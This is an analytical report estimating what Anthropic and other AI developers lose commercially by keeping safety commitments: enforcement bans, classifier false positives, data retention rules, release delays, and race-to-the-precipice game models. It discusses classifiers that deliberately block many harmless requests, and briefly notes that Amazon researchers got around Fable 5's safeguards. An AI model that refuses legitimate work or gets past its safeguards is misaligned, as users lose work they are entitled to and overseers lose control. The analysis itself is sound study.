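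The estimate in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) covers revenue that Anthropic recorded from accounts before it limited or ended their access, so it isn't a forecast of lost sales. Some of these customers may change their behaviour and stay, and Anthropic warns that others may return through new accounts. The estimate may also be too low, because better monitoring could uncover violations that Anthropic has missed.

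Not all of the revenue relates to safety. A company that resells its access to Claude could break commercial terms without making anyone less safe, and Anthropic would want to stop it even if it had made no safety commitments. The filing doesn't identify the customers or separate safety violations from commercial ones.

An estimator therefore has to guess both the share of this revenue that involves safety rules and the share of that part that enforcement permanently removes. At the third quarter's rate, 6% of revenue is about $1.0bn a quarter. If both shares are half, Anthropic loses about $250m of revenue a quarter, or $150m of profit at a 60% margin. The lost profit is $32m if both shares are a quarter and the disclosed percentage is 5%, and $400m if both are three-quarters and the percentage is 7%. Nearly all of that range comes from the two guesses, because the disclosed percentage varies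 by a factor of only 1.4.

In August and September, Anthropic expanded its systems for finding and restricting violators, so the third-quarter accounts include only part of the effect. The company expects the flagged customers' share of revenue to shrink, but a smaller share could mean that violators left, that they started following the rules or that they got better at avoiding detection.

### Refusing a class of customer

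In September 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its products, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies were getting around its existing ban on users in China through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. The company argued that Chinese law could compel such customers to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The new rule covers any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

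TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the possible effect of the ban on Anthropic's revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It also describes the ban as the first public move by a major US AI company to block customers over their ownership. If the revenue figure means $200m to $400m a year, the ban would cost Anthropic about 4% to 7% of its annualized revenue, based on $1.382bn in the third quarter of 2025.

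The bar on Chinese-controlled companies probably costs Anthropic more today. Its quarterly revenue is now about 12 times as high, so the same percentages would come to $2.5bn to $4.9bn a year. But these companies might have become a smaller part of the market for Claude even without the bar, because they can now buy much better Chinese models than they could in 2025. Some may also still be customers because they hide their ownership. This breaks Anthropic's terms, so their spending could be part of the 5% to 7%.

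Anthropic has found large-scale attempts to use Claude's answers to train competing models in authoritarian countries, a practice known as distillation. If the ban makes distillation harder, it protects future sales, which offsets part of the lost revenue. An estimator should include that gain in G. A company could reasonably adopt such a ban for purely commercial reasons, although Anthropic mainly cited national security.

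### Refusing a use

Anthropic put little revenue directly at risk by refusing to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon contract it announced in July 2025 had a ceiling of $200m over two years, or $100m a year, which is about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

The government's response put much more revenue at risk than the contract itself, because its ban covered all federal agencies and the supply-chain-risk label gives the Pentagon's contractors a reason to avoid Claude too. If customers outside the government withheld 1% of their spending because of the dispute, Anthropic would lose about $680m a year, nearly seven times the contract's annual value.

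Nobody has published an estimate of that percentage. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, but Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies routinely warn about policy changes, especially if they sell to the government. An estimator can learn from such a warning that the risk exists, but not how large it is.

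The courts have so far disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. Nolan reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The legal position affects the cost of keeping the commitment from now on. If the label costs Anthropic $500m of profit a year while it lasts, and there is a 30% chance that the court will remove it at the start of next year, the expected loss for that year is $350m. But C includes only the part of the loss that Anthropic could avoid by giving in. In February, accepting the Pentagon's terms would probably have prevented the whole dispute. If the government would now keep the label even after a concession,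 Anthropic would lose the same amount whether it kept or broke the commitment, so C would no longer include that loss.

### Safeguards that block legitimate work

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers that screen for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. At launch in June 2026, the older Opus 4.8 answered any request that a classifier flagged. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the classifiers would flag some harmless requests.

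Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. When the model returned after its June suspension, a new classifier blocked a technique that Amazon's researchers had used to get around the safeguards, but it also flagged routine coding and debugging requests more often.

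Outside testers triggered the classifiers more often than the 5% figure suggests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of its tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing firm, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. These tests contain far more science than ordinary use does, so they reflect a biologist's experience much better than the average customer's.

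When a safeguard diverts a task to a fallback model, the customer loses the difference in performance between the two models. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, and the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%, but the diverted tasks may have been harder. A later comparison avoids this problem by using the same tasks and model weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

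### From false positives to dollars

A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier flags. If nearly all customers are honest, nearly all flags are false positives. For example, if 5% of sessions trigger a classifier and one session in 1,000 comes from an attacker, 49 of every 50 flagged sessions are harmless even if the classifier catches every attacker.

If 5% of sessions are flagged, the effect on revenue depends on which customers are affected. If the flags are spread randomly, a customer with 100 sessions a month has a 99% chance of being flagged at least once. Almost all revenue is then exposed, but few customers would leave over an occasional weaker answer. If the flags mainly affect biologists and security engineers, little revenue is exposed, but those customers get almost no benefit from Fable 5 and have a strong reason to stop paying for it.

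The table applies the formula to $500m a month, roughly Fable 5's revenue in July. The 35% comes from Agents' Last Exam. The shares of revenue lost are assumptions, and the margin is 60%.

| Who meets the flags | Exposed revenue | Share lost | Lost revenue per month | Lost profit per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists with 5% of spending, in most sessions | $25m | 50% | $12.5m | $7.5m |
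| Everyone, occasionally | $500m | 1% | $5m | $3m |
| Customers with 35% of spending, often | $175m | 10% | $17.5m | $10.5m |

These figures are calculated as if annoyed customers stop buying only Fable 5. A customer who leaves Anthropic altogether takes away about ten times as much revenue, because Fable 5 made up about a tenth of spending on the company's models. A customer who moves to one of Anthropic's cheaper models costs the company less than the table shows.

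Even so, broad classifiers were probably much cheaper than waiting for better ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched with almost all biology queries blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. A one-month delay to Fable 5 would have cost roughly $90m to $570m of revenue by the formulas for delayed releases, whereas the largest loss from the classifiers in the table is $17.5m a month. That loss continues as long as the false positives do, but Anthropic cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% on August 7, two months after launch.

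That update could also help Anthropic measure the switching rate, the share of customers who leave because of the safeguards. Anthropic could compare spending by biology and healthcare customers before and after August 7 with spending by similar customers in other fields. If biology and healthcare spending rose faster after that date, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the revenue lost to the old classifier. The launch of Opus 5 two weeks earlier complicates the comparison because it also improved Fable 5's fallback model.

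The volume of complaints is a poor measure of lost revenue. Willison (2026) describes a "huge outcry" over the hidden safeguard against building rival language models, and Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's apology for it. Yet if revenue was proportional to traffic, the 0.03% of traffic that the safeguard affected was worth only about $150,000 a month. Any serious loss would have come from developers who no longer trusted Anthropic to tell them when it was limiting a model, and most of them would never have triggered the safeguard.

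Developers can also exempt some customers from a safeguard. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos. Exemptions recover sales to the specialists in the table's first row, but checking applicants takes staff time and some customers won't bother to apply.

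### Conditions on data

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 also put sales at risk. Anthropic keeps requests because it can detect some attacks only by looking across many of them, for instance when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one will work.

The rule put less revenue at risk than the reaction to it might suggest. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* shows that the rule changed nothing for consumers, whose data the company already kept, or for customers using less capable models. It affected only organisations that had arranged for zero data retention, under which Anthropic stored none of their prompts or answers. But many of these organisations are banks, hospitals and law firms, which can be large customers and may have legal duties of confidentiality.

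Some organizations refused the new terms. The day after Fable 5 launched, Microsoft, which resells Anthropic's models, told its own employees not to use it for work, according to *Zero, with an asterisk*, an online commentary on the policy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because that would have exposed its secret questions. Anthropic acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule difficult.

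The estimator has to work out what customers who refused the rule would have spent on Fable 5, because the rule applied from the model's first day and they never bought it. Suppose customers with zero retention account for 20% of Anthropic's July revenue of $5.4bn, and would have put a tenth of that spending into Fable 5. The exposed revenue is then $108m a month. If 60% of it comes from customers who reject the rule, and they do the same work on another Anthropic model at half the price, Anthropic loses about $32m a month.

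Over July and August, that comes to $65m, or 0.4% of the third quarter's revenue. On these assumptions, the rule could have caused very little of that quarter's slowdown, although Mowshowitz lists it among the causes. It could have caused more if customers moved whole projects to a rival, for instance because an engineering team preferred to buy all its models from one supplier.

Counting customers provides a check on such estimates. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each person who uses Claude Enterprise for work other than coding. A bank that cancelled access for 10,000 of these users would therefore reduce Anthropic's revenue by less than $9m a year. Anthropic has 11,900 customers that spend more than $100,000. If one in ten of them cut its spending by $100,000 a year,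 Anthropic would lose $119m in annual revenue.

Anthropic has since found a way to keep most of the monitoring while losing fewer sales. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on September 1, describes a system that Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software checks it for misuse and reports anything suspicious to the customer's staff. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with zero retention. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

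The new system may even win business. One professional services firm told Anthropic that the safeguards let it use AI in sensitive work where it previously couldn't. That firm's extra spending counts towards G only if it wouldn't have bought the same service with zero retention and no monitoring. Anthropic also had a competitive reason to act quickly. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack, a technology news site, so a customer unhappy with Anthropic's rule could get similar terms from OpenAI.

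Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, so it pays to build and run it. An estimate of C should include that engineering cost and, from September onwards, use the lower rate of lost sales. Applying the June rule's losses to a whole year would overstate the cost of the commitment.

### Removing a capability during training

A developer can also make a model less dangerous by leaving certain material out of its training. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

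Moonshot had a particular reason to choose this method because it planned to let anyone download the model's weights. People who run a model on their own computers can leave out the developer's classifiers. Adding a capability the model never learned is harder, although a skilled user could try to train it in.

Leaving a capability out of a model denies it to every customer, including those who would use it to defend their systems. Anthropic can give a vetted security company access to Mythos, but Moonshot would have to train and maintain a second version of its model to offer the missing skill to one customer.

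Estimating the revenue lost from the 9.5-point drop requires knowing how it affects what customers buy, because sales don't fall in proportion to test scores. Moonshot may lose almost nothing if Kimi K3.1 Pro is still the best model that a security company can download, but many buyers who care about security work could choose a rival if the lower score puts Kimi just behind it. Because the weights are public, other companies can also sell access to the model, so some of the lost revenue would never have gone to Moonshot.

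Removing a capability can also reduce the cost of other safeguards. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. That model's cybersecurity classifiers divert requests less often than Fable 5's. If the weaker hacking skills allowed Anthropic to relax the classifiers, an estimate should weigh the lost sales to security specialists against the revenue kept from ordinary programmers.

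## What a developer loses by giving up a lead over its rivals

A delay or restriction can keep costing a developer money after it ends if customers who left for a rival don't come back. Suppose a one-month delay loses $300m of sales and sends customers who spend $20m a month to a competitor. The $300m is a temporary loss because it stops growing when the model comes out. The $20m a month is a lasting loss, which adds $60m if those customers stay away for three months and $720m if they stay away for three years.

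The lasting loss depends on how much a developer gains from its release lead, the time between its release of a capability and a rival's release of an equal one. For decades, business researchers have argued about the value of going first, mostly using evidence from ordinary products.

### How going first can pay

Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) reviewed the research in *First-Mover Advantages* and found three main advantages to being first in a market. The first company can gain a technological lead, secure scarce resources before its rivals, and win customers who would later find it expensive or difficult to switch.

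Switching AI models has a cost, at least for businesses. A company that builds software on one model adjusts its instructions to that model and tests the results, and it has to repeat some of this work if it switches. Suppose it spends $100,000 a month on a model and a rival offers an equally good one for 20% less. Switching would save $20,000 a month, so if it takes $150,000 of engineers' time, the company would need seven and a half months to recover the expense, and both models will probably be out of date by then.

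Consumers can switch chatbots more easily, but many keep using the same one out of habit. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, describe a theory that buyers favour the first brand they use successfully because they know it works. A leader with more users also sees more of what people ask for and where its model fails. If its contracts allow it to use this data, the data helps it train the next model.

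A lead can also attract researchers and investors. It affects fundraising most just before a share sale. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. At the middle of that range, a 10% lower price would have reduced the proceeds by about $6bn. An estimator shouldn't add this reduction, or any other fall in the share price, to the lost sales.

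AI may offer a further advantage that ordinary products don't, since a developer can use its best model to help build the next one.

### Why followers often win

Followers also have advantages. According to Montgomery and Lieberman, they can benefit from the leader's investments without paying for them, and they can wait until it is clearer which technology works and what customers want. A change in technology can also give them a way into the market, and the leader may be slow to adapt.

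AI developers can copy each other unusually quickly. A rival can train on a leader's outputs, build the same capability later with cheaper computing power, and learn from the leader's mistakes. OpenAI introduced its data-retention rule two months after Anthropic's, so it had time to see how customers reacted.

Much of the early evidence that first movers have an advantage came from PIMS, a database in which managers described their own businesses. It left out companies that had failed, and managers called 52% of the businesses in it pioneers. Golder and Tellis avoided these problems by searching old magazines and books for the company that first sold each type of product. They studied 50 product categories, from cameras to disposable nappies, and had full results for 36.

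| | Pioneers in PIMS | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average market share | About 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Share that failed | Left out | 47% | 8% |
| Share still leading the market | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

Leaving out failures accounts for about half of the difference in market share. The surviving pioneers averaged a 19% share, which drops to 10% when the failures are counted as zero. Mistaken memories probably account for much of the rest. For example, 3M was selling an office copier nine years before Xerox, but many people think Xerox made the first one.

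The early leaders in the table are the companies with the largest share when the market began to grow. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, but only five years after it in markets that began after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis think they succeeded because they spotted an opportunity and committed a lot of money to it.

*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* finds that pioneers do worse in categories where buyers care most about quality, and that they have lower market shares and fail more often where later products improve a lot on early ones. Both conditions describe the market for AI models well. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998), in *Late Mover Advantage*, note that a late entrant can overtake a pioneer through innovation, as Gillette did in razors.

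These studies are an imperfect guide to safety delays. They cover decades, while most safety delays last weeks or months. They also measure market share instead of profit, and a pioneer can make a lot of money before it loses its lead. The median pioneer in the postwar categories led for five years. But the studies are good evidence that a developer that launches first shouldn't expect to keep its extra customers for ever. Lieberman seems to agree, since his business school's publication, UCLA Anderson Review, calls him arguably the field's loudest sceptic.

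### Claude's missed launch in 2022

Anthropic gave up the chance to go first with an AI chatbot. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic hadn't publicly committed to holding the model back, but keeping such a commitment would have lost it the same opportunity.

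Amodei has since called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI", according to NDTV. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, says the decision likely cost the company billions of dollars, but gives no calculation. But the decision improved Anthropic's reputation among people who work on AI safety, many of whom took it as a sign that the company put safety first.

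Anthropic might not have kept the consumer lead for long if it had launched first. It had only about 50 employees, and OpenAI was already working on similar products. Inside Retail reports that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, until rumours of Anthropic's project spurred Altman to act in mid-November 2022. ChatGPT came out about two weeks later. If rumours were enough to prompt that release, OpenAI would probably have responded within a few months to an actual launch in the summer.

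Even so, a cost in the billions is plausible. If launching first had given Anthropic a 5% chance of owning a consumer business worth $100bn today, that chance would have been worth $5bn.

ChatGPT's lead with consumers has lasted. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives it 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly four years after its launch. PPC Land reported that Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. The gap is wider than these totals suggest, because Gemini's monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month. Both companies count their own users, and neither total shows how many pay.

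### Anthropic's rise in business sales

Anthropic was also late in selling to businesses, but it caught up. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put it ahead of OpenAI in June 2026, largely because of its early focus on business customers. Days earlier, investors had valued Anthropic at $965bn, above OpenAI for the first time, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic has a similar lead over OpenAI in revenue. Benjamin Todd, who scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100bn by July. Anthropic's was $65bn, which leaves about $35bn for OpenAI. This is only a rough measure of market share because it mixes business and consumer sales, leaves out Google and every other developer, and may combine figures that the two companies calculate differently.

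Claude rose despite having less brand recognition than ChatGPT, as Fortune notes. Anthropic was also able to hire quickly after coming second. Its staff grew from about 300 to 950 in less than a year, up to November 2024, according to Contrary Research. PitchBook (2026) calculates that Anthropic had 37 cents of annualised revenue for each dollar of capital, compared with 16 cents for OpenAI. If losing the consumer market pushed Anthropic to sell to businesses sooner, Anthropic recovered part of the cost of the 2022 delay, though nobody can know what it would have done with a consumer hit.

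Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business sales, which also suggests that a leader can lose its position within a few years. Data on individual customers is harder to interpret. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an article on the company's prospectus. Net revenue retention usually compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, counting those who left as zero. By that definition, Anthropic's existing customers as a group spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

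Anthropic's 900% retention figure may not reflect customer loyalty, because growth this large can hide many departures. If customers responsible for 20% of the earlier spending had left, the rest could still have produced the 900% by spending about 11 times as much as before, instead of nine times. An estimator needs gross retention, which leaves out increases in spending. The figure also comes from a period when Anthropic was gaining on its rivals, so it may not predict what customers would do if its models fell behind.

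The third quarter of 2026 was a mild test of what a developer loses by giving up a lead. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI partly because the practical quality of its models dipped for a while. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47%, so a few months of weaker models slowed its growth without reversing it. It may have lost market share, though, if its rivals grew faster.

Businesses switch between models quickly, as Ramp's data on Fable 5 and Opus 5 suggested, but Anthropic makes both models, so it kept the customers. An estimator who assumes that customers change developers as readily as they change models would overestimate both the market share a developer would lose by delaying and how quickly it could win that share back.

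### The three-month gap to open models

A developer can keep a capability to itself only briefly before it appears in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated the gap between open-weight and closed models from benchmark scores collected by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

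Once an open model matches a closed one, any company with chips can sell the same capability, so the closed model's developer can charge little extra for it. If open models are three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half of the developer's lead, but a lead that short is worth less than one that lasts for years.

The practical gap may be longer than three months. Developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, and some businesses won't use a Chinese model even if its scores are as good. The comparison also leaves out the stronger models that the leading closed developers haven't released.

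### Whether research leads compound

Some people think short leads will become much more valuable as AI takes over AI research. A developer with a better model could use it to do research faster, build a still better model and pull further ahead. This is the core of Anthropic's business plan, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. The company calls it "closing the loop" and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the same phrase for a possible future stage in which AI agents can build and train models.

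A simple model separates the forces at work. Let L₀ be a developer's lead today, in months of ordinary progress. Each month, better research tools lengthen the lead by a fraction k, while copying and other catching up shorten it by a fraction m. After t months, the lead is

L = L₀e^((k − m)t)

A lead compounds only when k is larger than m. With k at 5%, a two-month lead grows to 6.6 months in two years if m is zero, but shrinks to about five days if m is 15%.

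The evidence on k is mixed. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that its engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. But code is only one part of research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet in October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

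A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. The October report has more weight because it includes measurements. Both statements could be true if progress would have slowed without AI's help, or if something changed in between.

Even a large speed-up wouldn't necessarily lengthen a lead, because k depends on how much more the leader's model speeds up research than the rival's slightly older one does. If AI doubles the speed of research at every leading developer, none of them gains on the others. A follower would then close a given gap in capability in half the time, so leads would get shorter.

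Computing power also limits how much a better model can help researchers, because they still have to run experiments. Anthropic spent about $9.7bn on computing power for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026). Garfinkle also argues that AI risks becoming a commodity over time, in which case customers would choose mostly on price and a lead would tend to shrink rather than compound.

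If leads compound, pausing training becomes much more expensive than delaying a release, because a pause delays the next research tool as well as the next product. After a year, a developer that loses six weeks of progress would be 2.5 months worse off if k exceeded m by 5 percentage points, but less than two weeks worse off if m exceeded k by 10 points.

### A formula for the lasting loss

An estimator can put these considerations together as

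lasting loss = share lost × market margin × persistence

The share lost is the fraction of the market that rivals have taken from the developer by the time its delayed model comes out. The market margin is the yearly profit, after inference costs, that all developers together earn from that market. Persistence converts one year's loss into a total, so a persistence of 3 means the total equals three years of loss at today's rate. The total counts only losses after release, because the temporary loss already covers the sales missed before then.

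Persistence depends on how quickly the developer regains its share, how fast the market grows and how heavily the estimator discounts later money. Over T years, it is

(1 − e^(−aT))/a

where a is the discount rate plus the recovery rate minus the growth rate. The recovery rate is 0.693 divided by the time in years that the developer needs to win back half of its lost share.

The table uses Todd's figure of $100bn for the size of the market and a gross margin of 60%, so gross profit across the market is $60bn a year. The developer loses one percentage point of market share, which at first is worth $600m of gross profit a year. The estimate covers five years and discounts future losses at 10% a year.

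| Time to win back half of the lost share | Persistence, no market growth | Lasting loss | Persistence, market grows 50% a year | Lasting loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 0.35 | $0.2bn | 0.41 | $0.2bn |
| 1 year | 1.2 | $0.7bn | 2.2 | $1.3bn |
| 5 years | 2.9 | $1.8bn | 7.9 | $4.7bn |
| Never | 4.0 | $2.4bn | 12.0 | $7.2bn |

The loss depends far more on persistence than on the gross margin or the share lost. Between the first and last rows, the loss rises 11-fold without market growth and about 30-fold with it. Raising the gross margin from 30% to 65% roughly doubles the loss, and raising the share lost from half a point to two points quadruples it.

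For businesses that pay by the token, it seems reasonable to assume that a developer would win back half of its lost share in three months to about a year, because most of them can switch at short notice and newer models keep giving them reasons to. Consumers might belong in the lower rows, since ChatGPT has led for nearly four years. But relying on one very successful product repeats the mistake that Golder and Tellis found in the older studies, because it leaves chatbots that launched early and lost their users out of the average.

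The cost of winning customers back limits the lasting loss. In the example, the lost share is worth $1bn of revenue a year. If discounts and advertising could recover it for 50 cents per dollar of yearly revenue, the developer would pay $500m and avoid most of the larger losses in the table. AI developers already spend heavily on marketing. Garfinkle puts Anthropic's spending at more than $3bn in the first half of 2026, about 18% of its revenue. Marketing works less well if the rival's model is still better, so the limit applies mainly to delays that end with the developer back at the frontier.

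## How rivals' behaviour changes the cost of a commitment

A delay costs a developer much less if its rivals delay too. Suppose developers A and B have similar models ready, and A has promised to hold its model back for six weeks. If B also waits, A sells the same model six weeks later in much the same market and loses $0.1bn. If B releases on time, it wins customers that A would have had, and A loses $2bn. With p as the chance that B waits, A's expected cost in billions of dollars is

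0.1p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 1.9p

That is $1.05bn if B is as likely to wait as not, and $0.29bn if B is 90% likely to wait.

An estimator also needs to know what B would do if A broke its promise, because C compares the two cases. The formula assumes that B would then release too. The table adds the remaining case, in which A releases alone, and shows A's gain or loss compared with both developers releasing on time.

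| | B waits | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | −$0.1bn | −$2bn |
| A releases | +$1.5bn | $0 |

Keeping the promise costs A $0.1bn if B copies whatever A does and $2bn if B releases regardless. If B waits regardless, it costs $1.6bn, because A gives up the chance to sell alone for six weeks. The cost is therefore low only when each developer's restraint depends on the other's, and A's promise costs almost as much when B promises unconditionally to wait as when B never waits.

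### How beliefs sustain or destroy restraint

Suppose breaking the promise would also cost A $0.5bn in lost trust. A then gains by keeping it if the cost of the delay, 2 − 1.9p, is below 0.5, which requires p to be above about 79%. At 80%, the delay costs $0.48bn, so A waits, but at 75% it costs $0.58bn, so A releases.

If B faces the same numbers, both developers would prefer that neither releases, since each would then lose $0.1bn, compared with $0.5bn of lost trust and no customers gained from the other if both release. But A will still release if it thinks B is about to, and B knows this, so a rumour about either company could lead both to release. Rumours of Anthropic's chatbot project seem to have hurried OpenAI into launching ChatGPT.

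### What the race models add

Most formal work on this problem builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out their model. Each competitor chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that it avoids disaster if it wins the race. A higher safety level slows it down. "Enmity", also between 0 and 1, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster, and at 1 the two are equally bad.

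Suppose A and B know each other's capabilities, and A's lead is large enough for it to stay ahead with a safety level 0.1 higher than B's. At an enmity of 1, B would drop all safety to win, so A can stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.2, B values a safe victory by A 80% as much as its own, so it won't cut its safety below 80% of A's. A's lead then has to cover only the remaining 20%, so A can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.5. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

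*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warns that competitors in such a race could keep cutting safety until winning is barely worth it, even counting every first-mover advantage. An estimator who assumes that rivals won't respond to a breach will therefore overstate V(break).

Jensen and co-authors (2023) study the "safety tax", the performance that a developer gives up by spending on safety, and how compute prices and subsidies affect that choice. They find that, for identical developers, more expensive compute increases safety only if performance responds more strongly to spending than safety does. According to Gan's summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors (2026) find that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

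In the models by Armstrong and Bueno de Mesquita, each developer makes one decision and can't respond to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a rate β. Safety knowledge advances at a speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

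The outcome depends on λ, the average rate of disaster if both firms race:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent restraint by both firms is not.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable, so beliefs decide which one happens.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and racing is not.

"Stable" means that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advances at 90% of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint possible at much lower risk, because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

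In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety research while its rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing after that, the leader ends up with 1.5% less value than if it had raced from the start. If the rival also slows down, the leader ends up with about 7% more, according to their formulas.

### Gan's three reasons to race

Gan divides the incentive to race into three parts, using a model of three labs over the same "takeoff period" as Gan's work on safety compute. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) before a lab will accept the delay.

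| Reason to want the month back | Reduction in cumulative hazard required |
| --- | --- |
| Discounting: later money is worth less | 0.25 points |
| Shared hazard: the lab counts only a third of the risk that its speed adds | 0.50 points |
| Contest: arriving earlier improves the odds of winning the prize | 7.5 points |
| Total for a racing lab | 8.25 points |

Under a common rule, discounting is the labs' only remaining reason to hurry, because they count all of the risk and one of them wins the prize whatever the speed. Three racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint value would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Removing only the contest for the prize would lengthen it to 55 months and cut the chance to 12%.

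These results depend heavily on how Gan set up the model. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their compute into research, and that choice largely determines the 7.5 points. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it before removing the shared hazard, but only 39% if Gan removes the hazard first.

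Gan's contest can also give a rough dollar cost. A one-month delay multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by about 0.93. For one of three equal labs, the chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 31.7%. If the prize is worth $100bn, the lab's expected loss is $1.6bn. If all three labs delay by a month, their chances don't change and this loss disappears.

### How much depends on the prize and on what rivals can see

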